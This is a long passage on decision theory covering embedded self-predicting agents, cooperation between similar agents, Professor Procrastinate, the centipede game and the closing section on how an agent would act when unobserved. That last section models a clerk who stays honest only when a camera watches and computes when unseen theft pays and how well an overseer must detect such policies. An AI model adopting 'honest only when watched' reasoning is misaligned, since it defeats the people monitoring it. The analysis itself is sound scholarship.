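Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, remove this separation. Their agent's hypotheses are "universes", each of which gives probabilities both for what the agent does and for what it then observes. Let *w*(λ | *h*) be the agent's credence in universe λ after history *h*. The agent's forecast of its own act is the weighted average

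ρ(*a* | *h*) = Σ *w*(λ | *h*) × λ(*a* | *h*)

When it does *a*, it learns from its act in the same way as it would from an observation:

*w*(λ | *h*, *a*) = *w*(λ | *h*) × λ(*a* | *h*) / ρ(*a* | *h*)

The agent then uses these new credences to predict what it will observe, and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under those predictions. It doesn't treat an act's probability as a reason to take it. When the agent evaluates a policy, it replaces its forecast of its own acts with that policy, so the forecast matters only through what the agent would learn from each act.

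The second formula divides by ρ(*a* | *h*), so the agent can never be certain that it won't take a given action. Meulemans and colleagues call this requirement a grain of uncertainty. The agent can easily meet it by giving some credence to a universe in which everything happens at random. They also prove that the agent's predictions converge on the truth if its hypotheses include the true universe. That universe contains the agent itself, so they need special constructions to include it among the hypotheses. One uses reflective oracles, and another is a new kind of predictor that can reason consistently about programs that use it.

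Neither condition makes the agent's view of untried acts sensible, as a small example shows. Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day and divides its credence among three universes:

- It always takes the 5 and gets 5 (credence 0.90).
- On 99% of days it takes the 5 and gets 5, and on the rest it takes the 10 and gets nothing (0.09).
- It takes either note at random and gets 0, 5 or 10 at random (0.01).

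Taking the 5 is worth 5 in all three. The value of taking the 10 depends on how many days the agent has already taken the 5 and been paid 5.

| Days spent taking the 5 | Value of taking the 10 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.24 |
| 1 | 2.42 |
| 2 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.13 |

At the start, taking the 10 would mainly suggest that everything is random. Each ordinary day makes that less credible, so taking the 10 would increasingly suggest the universe in which taking it pays nothing. The agent takes the 5 every day and its predictions all come true, even though it would have received 10 if it had ever taken the 10.

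Meulemans and colleagues prove that such traps are possible for any deterministic policy in any deterministic environment, because some set of beliefs makes that policy the agent's best response. Earlier writers called beliefs of this sort dogmatic. An ordinary agent can be dogmatic about what an act would cause, but this one can also take departing from its routine as strong evidence in itself that it lives in a bad universe.

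A prior that gave more credence to universes where the 10-dollar note pays 10 dollars would solve the problem in the example. Meulemans and colleagues discuss active exploration as a more general remedy. In Thompson sampling, for instance, an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its credences and acts on it for a while. They warn that the randomness can be dangerous and might incapacitate the agent. An agent that stays uncertain about its own policy therefore still needs to explore.

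### From similarity to cooperation

Because the agent learns about universes from its own acts, it can learn about other agents that resemble it. Take a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with these rewards:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Soares and Fallenstein use the same numbers. A causal agent defects here, as it did against its copy.

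Now suppose an agent of the kind that Meulemans and colleagues describe gives credence 0.45 to a universe in which both players cooperate, 0.45 to one in which both defect, and 0.05 to each of the two in which they differ. It starts out 50% confident that the other will cooperate. If it cooperates, this rises to 90%, and if it defects, it falls to 10%. So the values are:

- Cooperate: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8
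- Defect: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2

More generally, if the agent has credence *s* that the other player will act as it does, whichever act it chooses, then cooperating is worth 2*s* and defecting is worth 3 − 2*s*. The agent cooperates when *s* is greater than 0.75, so the two needn't be exact copies. In each universe the players act independently, and neither affects the other. Their acts are connected only through the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in.

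Demski and Garrabrant had asked how much "logical control" an agent has over something that merely resembles it. Meulemans and colleagues replace the question of control with a measure of how strongly the agent's beliefs link its policy to its environment, which includes the other players. For a universe λ made up of policy π and environment ν, the degree of functional similarity is

*S* = log [ *w*(λ) / (*w*(π) × *w*(ν)) ]

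This compares the agent's credence in the combination with the credence it would have if the two parts were independent. In the example, a universe in which both cooperate scores log₂(0.45 / 0.25), or about 0.85 bits, and one in which they differ scores about −2.32 bits. The credence-weighted average is 0.53 bits. An average of zero would mean the agent's beliefs about itself and its environment are independent, so it would behave like an ordinary agent that treats the two as separate.

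A high average doesn't always mean that cooperating is better. If the agent were 90% confident that the other would do the opposite of what it did, the average would still be 0.53 bits, but cooperating would be worth 0.2 and defecting 2.8. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that their measure detects any link between policy and environment, whether or not the link comes from similarity.

Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons to expect real similarity between agents. Agents may have a common origin, as when several AI systems run on the same underlying model or when animals share genes. They may also arrive separately at the same solution to a similar task. A prior that favours simple universes captures both. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe each of two players, a universe containing both may need about 2,000. If the players share most of their code, the universe may need little more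 than 1,000, and the prior gives it far more weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that universal simplicity priors of this kind always link policies and environments, and that for some pairs the degree of similarity is arbitrarily large.

This answers the objection that the agent cooperates only because someone built in an assumption of similarity, but the agent may still misjudge a particular opponent. Meulemans and colleagues point out that even a strong link in the prior may leave the agent's predictions unchanged. When such agents play repeatedly and the true universe is among their hypotheses, they come close to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs match what happens. In a prisoner's dilemma between copies, both agents can keep cooperating in such an equilibrium.

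### What conditional credences leave open

The agent in this framework asks what it would learn from an act. It never supposes that its program returns an output it doesn't return, so it doesn't need a theory of counterpossibles. Meulemans and colleagues set aside functional decision theory as hard to formalise for sequences of choices. They choose evidential decision theory because it gives agents new ways to cooperate and suits the large neural networks behind current AI systems, which also estimate conditional probabilities.

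Avoiding counterpossibles in this way brings back the older objections to evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues describe their agents as behaving as if their acts decide which universe they live in. This description seems apt when an agent faces an exact copy of itself, since the same program produces both acts. It is much less apt for Susan, whose lesion links her smoking to her cancer. The measure of similarity can't distinguish the two cases, because a common cause links policy and environment in the agent's beliefs just as shared code does. The homeowner with the termite letter would also pay if her hypotheses matched the story, although paying wouldn't help her house.

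Like Eells, a defender could reply that an agent that accurately predicts its own act learns little from doing it. That is true of the act it expects to take, but the agent must still compare that act with the others. Suppose two copies have cooperated a thousand times, and each is almost certain that both will do so again. Ignoring later rounds, cooperating is worth 2. Let *s* be an agent's credence that its copy defects, given that the agent itself defects. Defecting is worth 3 − 2*s*, so the agent keeps cooperating only if *s* exceeds 0.5.

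Neither copy ever defects, so neither learns whether its value of *s* is right. An agent that knows its opponent is an exact copy has good reason to set *s* close to 1. But an agent that has only its record of past play must get *s* from whichever hypotheses still allow it to defect. The agent in the earlier example likewise got its low estimate of the 10-dollar note's value from a universe it had never seen.

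## Later choices, and choices the agent's own plan rules out

Self-AIXI chooses only its present act and predicts its later ones. People do the same when they doubt they will keep to a plan. This causes difficulty when the best plan starts with a step that is a mistake unless they also take the next one.

### Professor Procrastinate

The philosopher Holly Smith published the standard example in 1978, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) retells it. A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper she will soon present as a job talk. If he accepts and writes the review, she will get a first-rate job offer. If he declines, she will ask someone else, get mediocre comments and receive a second-rate offer. If he accepts but doesn't write it, she will get no offer at all. Nothing would stop him from writing the review, but he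 knows he tends to put things off.

Suppose that accepting and writing is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing is worth 0. He thinks it 90% likely that he wouldn't write:

- Accept: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1
- Decline: 5

Accepting is better only if he is more than 50% confident that he would write. Spohn and Levi can allow this forecast, because they object only to credences about the choice an agent is making now.

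### Planning around the forecast

Actualists hold that what a person ought to do now depends on what he would in fact do later, so they say Procrastinate should decline. Decision theorists call an agent sophisticated if it plans this way. It predicts its last choice first and works back to the present, treating its later acts as events to predict. A naive agent picks the best complete plan and takes the first step without considering whether it will carry out the rest. A naive Procrastinate accepts, and the student gets nothing nine times out of ten.

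The case for sophistication is strong when a choice affects only the agent's own interests. The philosopher Christopher Woodard imagines a woman who would benefit from a trip but is afraid of flying. If she buys a plane ticket, she won't board the plane. This seems clearly relevant to whether she should buy the ticket.

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, who defended actualism in 1986, value an option by what would happen if the agent took it, including what the agent would do later. They apply this rule to whole courses of action as well as single steps. Procrastinate therefore ought to decline if he compares accepting with declining, but he ought to accept and write if he compares complete courses. The view thus appears to give him duties he can't fulfil together.

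Jackson and Pargetter answer, in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that Procrastinate ought to decline only because he wouldn't write if he accepted. If he did accept and write, that would no longer be true of him, so he would have had no duty to decline and would have done everything he ought to do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this view requires giving up a principle that most people take for granted, that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. Jackson and Pargetter say that Procrastinate ought to accept and write, but deny that he ought to accept.

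Opponents reply that actualism lets people use their own bad character as an excuse. Suppose a murderer would kill ten people tomorrow if he killed nobody today, but would kill nobody tomorrow if he killed one person today. He could easily kill nobody today and nobody tomorrow. Yet if he compares only his options for today, actualism implies that he should kill someone.

A sophisticated agent's forecast of its later choices can also depend on what it is about to do. Schwarz describes a procrastinator who has a phone call to make but would rather play the computer game Farmville. When he is about to make the call, he thinks of himself as someone who gets things done, so he expects he would also make it later and might as well play now. Once he turns back to the game, he has no reason to expect that he will call later, so he had better call now. His choice is unstable in the same way as the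 choice between Damascus and Aleppo, except that here the shifting forecast is about his own later conduct. An evidential agent avoids this instability because it judges each option by the later conduct it would expect given that option.

### Treating the later choice as still open

Possibilists hold that a person ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts he can perform over his life. Procrastinate can accept and then write, so on this view he ought to accept. Critics object that if he accepts, he will bring about the worst result, because he won't write, and that possibilists must give the same advice however terrible that result is. Possibilists answer that he has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, and a conditional obligation to decline given that he won't write.

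They treat advice in a similar way. A friend who knows Procrastinate well should tell him to decline, which seems to imply that he ought to decline. The philosopher Fred Feldman replies with the case of a contrary child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right, even though he ought to. The case shows that good advice can differ from a true statement of what someone ought to do, but it doesn't help when the adviser and the agent are the same person. Procrastinate can't usefully tell himself something he believes to be false. If he accepts the forecast, the obligation he can act on is the possibilist's conditional one, which matches the actualist's verdict.

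Whether Procrastinate's forecast justifies declining depends largely on why he wouldn't write the review. Smith distinguished two senses in which someone can do a thing later. In the first, he can do it if he could take each step when its time came. In the second, he can do it only if he would do it later provided that he wanted to now. Procrastinate can write the review in the first sense, but the story may not include enough detail to settle whether he can in the second. If a firm decision today would get the review written, his forecast only reflects his present unwillingness, and declining because of it is an evasion. If nothing he could intend today would make a difference, his later conduct is outside his present control. Philosophers called securitists let an agent take its later failures as given only when they are outside its present control in this way. This makes the forecast seem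 much less like an excuse, although an agent may find it hard to tell which case it is in.

Edward McClennen defended another alternative to sophistication in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent adopts the best plan and later carries it out because it adopted it, even if its preferences at that point would otherwise favour something else. Suppose that by the deadline an evening off will look better to Procrastinate than writing. If he is sophisticated, he foresees this and declines, for a value of 5. If he is resolute, he accepts and writes, for a value of 10, and he doesn't need to pay anyone to hold him to it. Parfit's traveller would also be resolute if she handed over her 1,000 dollars on reaching the city.

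Greene (2013) notes in *Rationality and Success* that standard decision theory requires agents to privilege the perspective they have at the time of decision. Resolute choice gives some of that authority to the perspective the agent had when making the plan. This is easier to accept for Procrastinate than for the traveller. Writing the review still does some good when the deadline comes, and he might endorse it on reflection, whereas the traveller gains nothing by paying once she has arrived.

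However, an agent can't become resolute just by deciding to be. If Procrastinate has resolved to write many reviews and has written one in ten, then accepting is still worth 1, even if he resolves to write this one. McClennen's argument gives him a reason to become someone who keeps his resolutions, and to write the review once he has accepted, but it doesn't justify assuming today that he will write it.

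### When a forecast becomes an excuse

White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, looks for a position between ignoring such forecasts and treating them like any other evidence. He imagines asking a friend how the friend will use a large windfall. The friend agrees that he should save it, but says he will probably gamble it away, as anyone who knows him would predict. His mistake is to treat his own conduct as a matter for speculation. The philosopher Berislav Marušić calls this "epistemic evasion", and thinks people commit it whenever they use evidence to answer a question they should answer by deciding.

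White thinks this goes too far. A woman might want to phone her mother on Mother's Day but know that she usually ends up saying something cruel. She can predict that she would do so again and still accept that the cruelty would be her own choice, denying only that she can decide now, before she picks up the phone, whether she will be cruel. Sending an email instead is then a responsible way to deal with her temper.

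A simple comparison of expected values would support the email, but it would also support some much worse reasoning. A friend has trusted Pierre with an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and is sure to reveal this one eventually, so he tells it now, when it will impress the popular crowd. A man on a diet expects to abandon it within days, so he sees no point in refusing today's pizza. Both may have their probabilities right, but White objects that they are taking advantage of their faults instead of trying to limit the damage.

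White proposes an anti-opportunism constraint to separate the cases. Let *A* be the best course of action, *B* the second best, and *C* what happens if the agent starts on *A* and fails to finish. Some reasons for preferring *B* to *C* are also reasons for preferring *B* to *A*. The constraint excludes these, because the agent would have to set them aside if it could rely on itself. The remaining reasons must be enough to justify *B*, given the risk of ending up with *C*. Sparing the mother's feelings counts because it is a reason to prefer the email to a cruel call, but not to a kind call. Impressing the crowd is a reason to tell the secret now rather than later to no benefit, but it doesn't count because it is also a reason against keeping the secret.

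The constraint can change what Procrastinate should do. Suppose declining is worth 5, partly because the student gets some help from someone else and partly because Procrastinate can go away for the weekend. The weekend doesn't count, because it is also a reason to prefer declining to accepting and writing. If the student's share is 4, he may decline, since 4 is more than the 1 he expects from accepting. If her share is 0.5 and the weekend accounts for the other 4.5, he must accept and try, although his full calculation favours declining by 5 to 1.

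White is less sure about Patty, who is trying to give up smoking but keeps a nearly full packet because she will probably start again and would like to save 10 dollars. Keeping the packet is compatible with giving up for good, so the constraint doesn't forbid it. But throwing it away would help her to succeed, and White calls such steps agency-supporting acts. He is inclined to think that someone deciding whether to take one should give less weight to how much worse off it would leave her if she failed. He admits that expected value may already explain the intuition, because even a small increase in Patty's chance of giving up could be worth more than 10 dollars.

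### A game of three moves

Procrastinate will face his later choice if he accepts. A player in a game may also have to think about an excluded situation, one that can't arise if she follows her own plan. The best-known example is the economist Robert Rosenthal's centipede game. In a short version, Ann moves first and third, and Bob moves second. At each move, the player can stop the game or let it continue.

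| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at the first move | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at the second move | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at the third move | 4 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 6 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end, as a sophisticated planner would:

1. At the third move, Ann gets 4 by stopping and 3 by continuing, so she would stop.
2. At the second move, Bob gets 4 by stopping. If he continues, Ann will stop and he will get 3, so he would stop.
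3. At the first move, Ann gets 2 by stopping. If she continues, Bob will stop and she will get 1, so she stops.

Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 1, although both would do better if play reached the third move. This result depends on how confident each player is that the other would stop. If Bob has credence *x* that Ann would continue at the third move, continuing is worth 3 + 3*x* to him, which is more than the 4 he gets by stopping when *x* is above one third. If Ann plans to stop at the third move and has credence *y* that Bob would continue, continuing is worth 1 + 3*y* to her, which is more than the 2 she gets by stopping when *y* is above one third.

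### What a strategy says about a move that never comes

Game theorists use "strategy" for what decision theorists call a policy, so a strategy for Ann must give an act for both of her moves. In two of her four strategies, she stops at her first move. These two differ only in whether she would stop or continue at the third move, which she never reaches. The economist Ariel Rubinstein argued in 1991 that such a strategy can't simply be Ann's plan. She doesn't need to plan for a move that she is about to prevent, just as someone who has decided not to apply for a job doesn't need to plan what to wear to the interview.

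Rubinstein suggested reading the extra part of Ann's strategy, which covers choices her own plan rules out, as a belief that other players hold about her. This fits backward induction, since Bob can't choose without a view about what Ann would do next. But it means that Ann's strategy combines her choice of first move with Bob's belief about the third, and she doesn't choose what Bob believes.

One could also read the entry as a counterfactual about Ann's character, saying what she would do at the third move if she had continued at the first. Its truth would not depend on what Bob thinks. (The clerk's conduct in an empty shop raises a similar question if the manager never leaves.) This counterfactual is difficult to assess because the actual Ann stops at the first move, and an Ann who had continued might differ from her in ways that also affect the third. The longest-running dispute about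 the game centres on whether that matters.

### Aumann's theorem

In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), Robert Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games like this one, where players move in turn and see every earlier move. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) describes his model, in which each possible state fixes a strategy for every player. The model divides the states into groups for each player, who knows which group contains the actual state but can't tell apart the states within it. Every player knows her own strategy.

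A player is rational at a move if she doesn't know of another strategy that would give her more from that move onwards. Aumann's proof assumes substantive rationality, which means that players are rational in this sense at every move, including those they know play won't reach. The proof follows the three steps above. Ann's strategy must stop at the third move. Bob knows this, so his strategy must stop at the second. Ann knows that, so she stops at the first.

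The theorem assumes more knowledge than the players need. In *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, Balkenborg and Winter showed that each player has to know only that players are rational at later moves. So Bob can think that Ann's first move wasn't sensible, as long as he thinks she will be sensible at the third move. But a strange first move might make him doubt that.

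### What reaching the second move would show

Suppose Bob was certain that Ann would stop, but she didn't, and now he has to move. He might conclude that she made a mistake. In that case, as Pacuit and Roy point out in lecture slides, rationality is not common knowledge. Yet the argument for Ann stopping relied on what Bob would do at this move, and it assumed that he would still trust her to be rational.

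Ken Binmore raised this objection in 1987, arguing that rational players wouldn't necessarily follow backward induction after someone had departed from it. What Bob should do depends on how he explains the departure.

| Bob's explanation of Ann's first move | What he expects at the third move | His better move |
|---|---|---|
| She meant to stop and slipped | She will stop | Stop |
| She was betting that he would continue | She will stop | Stop |
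| She is someone who always continues | She will continue | Continue |

Continuing is worthwhile only if the last explanation is true, and he needs to give it a credence of just over one third to continue. Once something has happened that everyone's initial knowledge of Ann's rationality ruled out, he can't use that knowledge, or the fact that she is rational, to decide which explanation to prefer.

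Robert Stalnaker proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality does not imply backward induction, which seems to contradict Aumann's theorem. Aumann and Stalnaker both require that a player would be rational at a given move if she were to reach it, but they interpret "if she were to reach it" differently. Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* gives a formal model in which both results hold.

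A game in which the players share all their interests shows the difference. Ann and Bob move in the same order as before, and each gets 2 if Ann stops first, 1 if Bob stops, 0 if Ann stops at the third move and 3 if nobody stops. Under backward induction, nobody stops and each gets 3. But suppose that Ann would in fact continue at the third move, while Bob would stop if he got to move. Ann knows this, so she stops at once and each gets 2.

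On Aumann's interpretation, Bob's plan to stop at the second move is irrational. He knows that Ann plans to continue at the third move. If one holds that knowledge fixed and evaluates his plan from the second move onwards, stopping gives him 1 when continuing would give him 3. On Stalnaker's interpretation, one asks what Bob would believe if he found himself at the second move. Ann would have got there by a blunder, since she knew that he would stop. He might then expect her to blunder again, and if he were more than two-thirds sure of it, stopping would be his better choice. Ann doesn't in fact blunder, everyone is rational by this standard, and everyone knows it, yet they miss the best result.

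Without being irrational, Bob could expect Ann to blunder again after just one blunder, though that would be harsh. Aumann's theorem therefore depends on the players holding certain beliefs fixed when they suppose they have reached an excluded move. One of these beliefs is Bob's knowledge of Ann's strategy, even though her first move has just contradicted part of it.

### Avoiding the excluded moves

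Aumann rejects the charge that his argument undermines itself. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, also shows that for the centipede game, one can do without the disputed counterfactual. He assumes only that players choose rationally at the moves that play actually reaches, which he calls material rationality, and that this is common knowledge at the start. In the three-move game, the argument rules out the later moves one at a time, starting from the end:

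1. If play reached the third move, Ann would be rational there and would stop. Everyone knows this, so nobody expects play to go further.
2. If Bob let play reach the third move, he would therefore know that he was getting 3 when he could have had 4. So play never reaches the third move, and everyone knows this too.
3. If Ann let play reach the second move, she would know that Bob was about to stop and that she was getting 1 when she could have had 2. So she stops at once.

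Material rationality doesn't require anyone to be rational at a move that play doesn't reach. The result doesn't extend to all games, as the game of shared interests shows. If Ann stops at the first move of that game, play reaches no other move, and stopping is rational given what Bob would do. So Ann and Bob can end up with 2 each even when they have common knowledge of material rationality.

The proof also depends on what Bob knows when he moves, as Aumann shows with a three-state model of the centipede game.

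| State | Ann's first move | Bob's move | Ann's third move |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Continue | Continue | Stop |
| β | Stop | Continue | Continue |
| γ | Stop | Stop | Continue |

Before play begins, Bob can't tell α from β, and Ann can't tell β from γ. In α, play reaches the third move and Bob gets 3, although stopping would have given him 4. He didn't know at the start that stopping would be better, because the state could have been β. Ann's strategy in β is to continue at the third move, which would bring Bob 6 if he continued, but she stops at her first move, so the third is never reached. If Bob's rationality depends only on what he knew at the start, this unused part of Ann's strategy is enough for him to count as rational. Aumann's proof instead uses what Bob knows when his turn comes. By then he has seen Ann continue, so he knows that the state is α and that stopping would be better.

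Common knowledge is also a demanding assumption. Aumann notes that it means absolute certainty here, and that a probability of 1 isn't enough. Bob therefore can't even slightly suspect that Ann is the kind of person who continues.

### Tools for supposing what one is sure won't happen

In 1975 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed removing the certainty by assuming that a player who means to take one action has a small chance of taking another by mistake, as if her hand had trembled. Every move then has some chance of occurring, so no player has to reason from something she had ruled out. One solves the game with these trembles and then lets their probability shrink towards zero.

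If Ann trembles with probability ε at the third move, continuing is worth 3 + 3ε to Bob, so he stops if ε is below one third, and the backward induction result still holds. It holds because Selten's trembles are independent, so a slip at the first move doesn't make another at the third more likely.

With a different source of surprises, the answer changes. Suppose Bob starts with a credence of 0.01 that Ann always continues, and otherwise takes her to be a player who means to stop and slips one time in a thousand. When she continues, his credence that she always does so becomes

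0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91

Continuing is then worth about 5.73 to him, so he continues. If she slipped one time in ten, the same credence would rise only to about 0.09, continuing would be worth about 3.55, and he would stop. Both explanations are unlikely beforehand, and his choice depends on which is less unlikely.

A calculating Ann could exploit this by continuing at the first move to pass for a habitual continuer, then stopping at the third. Bob has to allow for that, so her first move is weaker evidence that she continues out of habit. If one ignores slips, the two are in equilibrium when a calculating Ann continues about 2% of the time and Bob continues a third of the time. A 1% doubt about her character is therefore enough that the game is no longer certain to end at once.

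A second tool keeps the certainty and changes the mathematics. The philosopher Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi each developed theories in which conditional probabilities are basic and not ratios, so Cr(*C* | *B*) can have a value even if Cr(*B*) is zero. The two must satisfy a product rule:

Cr(*B* and *C*) = Cr(*B*) × Cr(*C* | *B*)

Let *B* be "Ann continues at the first move" and *C* be "Ann would continue at the third". Bob can give *B* a credence of 0 and still have a definite credence in *C* given *B*, which he can use to decide what to do if she does continue. But the rule Cr(*B* and *C*) = Cr(*B*) × Cr(*C* | *B*) then becomes 0 = 0 × Cr(*C* | *B*), which any number satisfies, so it doesn't help him find the right credence. An agent that is certain of its own act has the same problem when it values the acts it won't take.

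The game theorist Dov Samet offered a third tool, hypothetical knowledge, in 1996. Aumann's model records what a player knows in each state. Samet added what the player would have known if some hypothesis had been true. In a state where Ann stops, Bob knows that she stops. Samet's model can also represent that if she had continued, he would have known that she was going to continue again. Since nobody can know a falsehood, Bob couldn't still know that Ann stops in the hypothetical case, and Samet's addition specifies what he would know instead. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, a survey, lists Samet with Binmore and Stalnaker among those who concluded that the standard models are incomplete.

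According to Bonanno, Samet's paper also introduced behavioural models, in which a state records what the players do but not their complete strategies. If Ann stops at once in a state, that state has no entry for her third move, so Rubinstein's question about how to read that entry doesn't arise.

### Revising beliefs and describing the world

In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bonanno distinguishes between the two things these tools describe, which are what would in fact happen if some condition held and what a player would believe on supposing that it held. In his example, a woman who wants hot water faces two taps whose labels someone has swapped. If she turned on the tap marked "cold", she would get hot water. She believes it would give cold water, so she turns on the tap marked "hot", which is not irrational. Bonanno concludes that the rationality of a choice depends on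 beliefs about what would happen.

Bonanno represents these beliefs with a function *f*(ω, *E*). For each state ω and supposition *E*, it gives the states in which *E* is true that the player would consider possible on that supposition. The rules for such functions make a player's beliefs consistent with one another but hardly restrict their content. Bonanno quotes a comic strip in which a father asks his son whether he would jump off a bridge if all his friends did. The son says he probably would, because many of his friends are sensible and afraid of heights, so if they all jumped, the bridge is more likely to have been on fire than they are to have all gone mad at once.

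The son has to give up either his belief that his friends are sane or his belief that the bridge is safe. Anyone who supposes that a rational player has acted differently also has to give up a belief. Bonanno considers a woman who has chosen *A* because she expects her opponent to choose *C*. In the nearest case where she chooses *B* instead, either she still expects *C* and is irrational, or she is still rational and thinks that her opponent may choose something else. Likewise, when Bob supposes that Ann has continued, he has to either doubt her rationality or revise what he thought she believed about him.

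The distinction between the two kinds of claim also lets both sides of the dispute be right about Ann. It may be objectively true that if she had continued by accident, she would have stopped at the third move. But Bob, on seeing her continue, may still be disposed to believe that she would continue again. Aumann's proof uses the first claim as if Bob would still believe it after seeing her continue, while Stalnaker and Binmore ask why he should.

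One could settle the matter by restricting how players revise their beliefs. For the prisoner's dilemma, some theorists require that when a player supposes that she defects, she doesn't change her mind about what the other player might do. Without this restriction, a player may believe that the other will match her choice, and may cooperate for that reason. Those who favour the restriction argue that the players choose separately, so neither can influence the other. An analogous rule for the centipede game would forbid Bob to change his mind about Ann's third move after seeing her first move. That rule is harder to defend because Ann makes both moves, and people ordinarily treat what someone has just done as evidence of what she will do next.

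Backward induction nevertheless needs something close to it. Bonanno (2013), in *An epistemic characterization of generalized backward induction*, gives a condition that he considers conceptually the same as common belief in future rationality, which the game theorist Andrés Perea proposed. Under Bonanno's condition, Bob keeps believing that Ann will choose rationally at the third move, however he explains her first. If he instead concludes that she always continues, he violates the condition, but his beliefs can still be coherent.

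## What the agent would do if nobody were watching

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of a shepherd who finds a ring that can make him invisible. The shepherd uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon claims that a just man and an unjust man would behave alike if each had such a ring. A man who has always lived among witnesses can't check this against experience. He has to guess what he himself would do unobserved, much as Bob had to guess what Ann would do at a move she was never going to reach.

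### Three ways to suppose it

Suppose the shop's manager watches the clerk through a camera, which has a light that normally shows when it is running. If the clerk asks himself what he would do if nobody were watching, he could have any of these cases in mind:

- The manager switches the camera off and the light goes out, so he knows that nobody is watching.
- The camera breaks but the light stays on, so nobody is watching and he doesn't know it.
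- The light fails while the camera keeps running, so he wrongly believes that nobody is watching.

A policy assigns an act to each observation, so the clerk can act differently only if he observes something different. Suppose he gains 1 from a theft nobody sees and loses 10 from a theft someone sees. The cases below are for a clerk who is honest only when he believes someone is watching.

| | What he observes | What he does | Effect on his payoff |
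|---|---|---|---|
| Watching stops and he knows it | Light off | Steals | +1 |
| Watching stops and he doesn't know it | Light on | Stays honest | 0 |
| He wrongly believes watching has stopped | Light off | Steals | −10 |

A self-model can represent the absence of monitoring if it specifies what the agent would do given what it would observe in that case. If the camera breaks but its light stays on, the clerk does whatever he does now. The results may still differ, since a clerk who always steals would be 11 better off if the camera broke, even though he would act the same way.

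Which case matters also depends on the owner's concern. An owner who worries that the camera might break needs to know only how the clerk behaves with the light on, but one who is thinking of taking the camera down needs to know what the clerk does with the light off.

Real observations rarely settle whether anyone is watching. If the clerk's credence that someone is watching is *w*, stealing changes his expected payoff by

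(1 − *w*) × 1 − *w* × 10 = 1 − 11*w*

He expects to gain by stealing only if *w* is below 1/11, or about 9%. If the light is off but he thinks there is a 20% chance of a second camera, he expects to lose 1.2 by stealing. To predict what he would do alone, he has to know both how much he wants the money and how sure he would be that he was alone.

### When others can detect the policy

Let the job be worth 5 to the clerk, and suppose that the camera runs half the time and the light is reliable. His four policies are then worth:

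| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Always honest | 5 |
| Honest only when watched | 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 |
| Honest only when alone | 5 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 |
| Always steal | 5 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 |

Being honest only when watched is the best policy as long as nobody can distinguish it from honesty. Suppose the owner can assess the clerk before she hires him. With probability *t* she detects that he would steal when alone and doesn't hire him, which leaves him with 0. His policy is then worth 5.5(1 − *t*), so honesty is better once *t* exceeds 1/11. (The figure matches the earlier one by coincidence.) If the camera runs for a fraction *m* of the time, the threshold is (1 − *m*)/(6 − *m*), which is about 2% if the camera runs nine-tenths of the time and about 17% if it never runs. The more often the clerk can steal unseen, the more reliably the owner must detect his policy for honesty to be the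 better choice.

Glaucon's ring would not protect the clerk here, because it hides only what its wearer does. A good judge of character might have kept the shepherd away from the palace before he used the ring.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier called people like this clerk translucent. Others can judge a translucent agent's dispositions better than by guessing, but without the certainty they would have about a transparent agent's. Gauthier argued that translucent agents have reason to become disposed to keep agreements with others who will do the same, because people who recognise this disposition will make agreements with them.

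This argument concerns the policy the clerk has when the owner is deciding whether to hire him. By the time he stands at the till with the light off, she has already hired him, and stealing would gain him 1. Parfit's traveller was in the same position once she reached the city. Gauthier held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Causal theorists deny this. The clerk has to know which view he will take once he has the job. If he expects to reason causally at the till, stealing when alone is already his policy at the interview, even if he sincerely intends to be honest. With *t* at 0.3, this policy is worth 3.85 to him, compared with 5 for honesty.

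### Games between translucent players

Game theorists usually assume that players are opaque, so that if one switches strategy, the others keep theirs. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, drop this assumption. In their example, each of two firms must decide whether to sue the other. A firm that sues gets a small reward *r* whatever the other does, and a firm that is sued pays a large penalty *p*. Each firm must first discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak.

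Suppose each firm plans not to sue, and believes that a decision to sue would leak with probability ε, in which case the other firm would sue too. Staying with the plan is worth 0, and switching is worth

*r* − ε*p*

With a reward of 1, a penalty of 20 and a 10% chance of a leak, switching to suing has an expected payoff of −1, so neither firm sues. If leaks were impossible, both firms would sue and each would end up with −19. Halpern and Pass add that individuals may be in a similar position, since guilt can show in a person's face.

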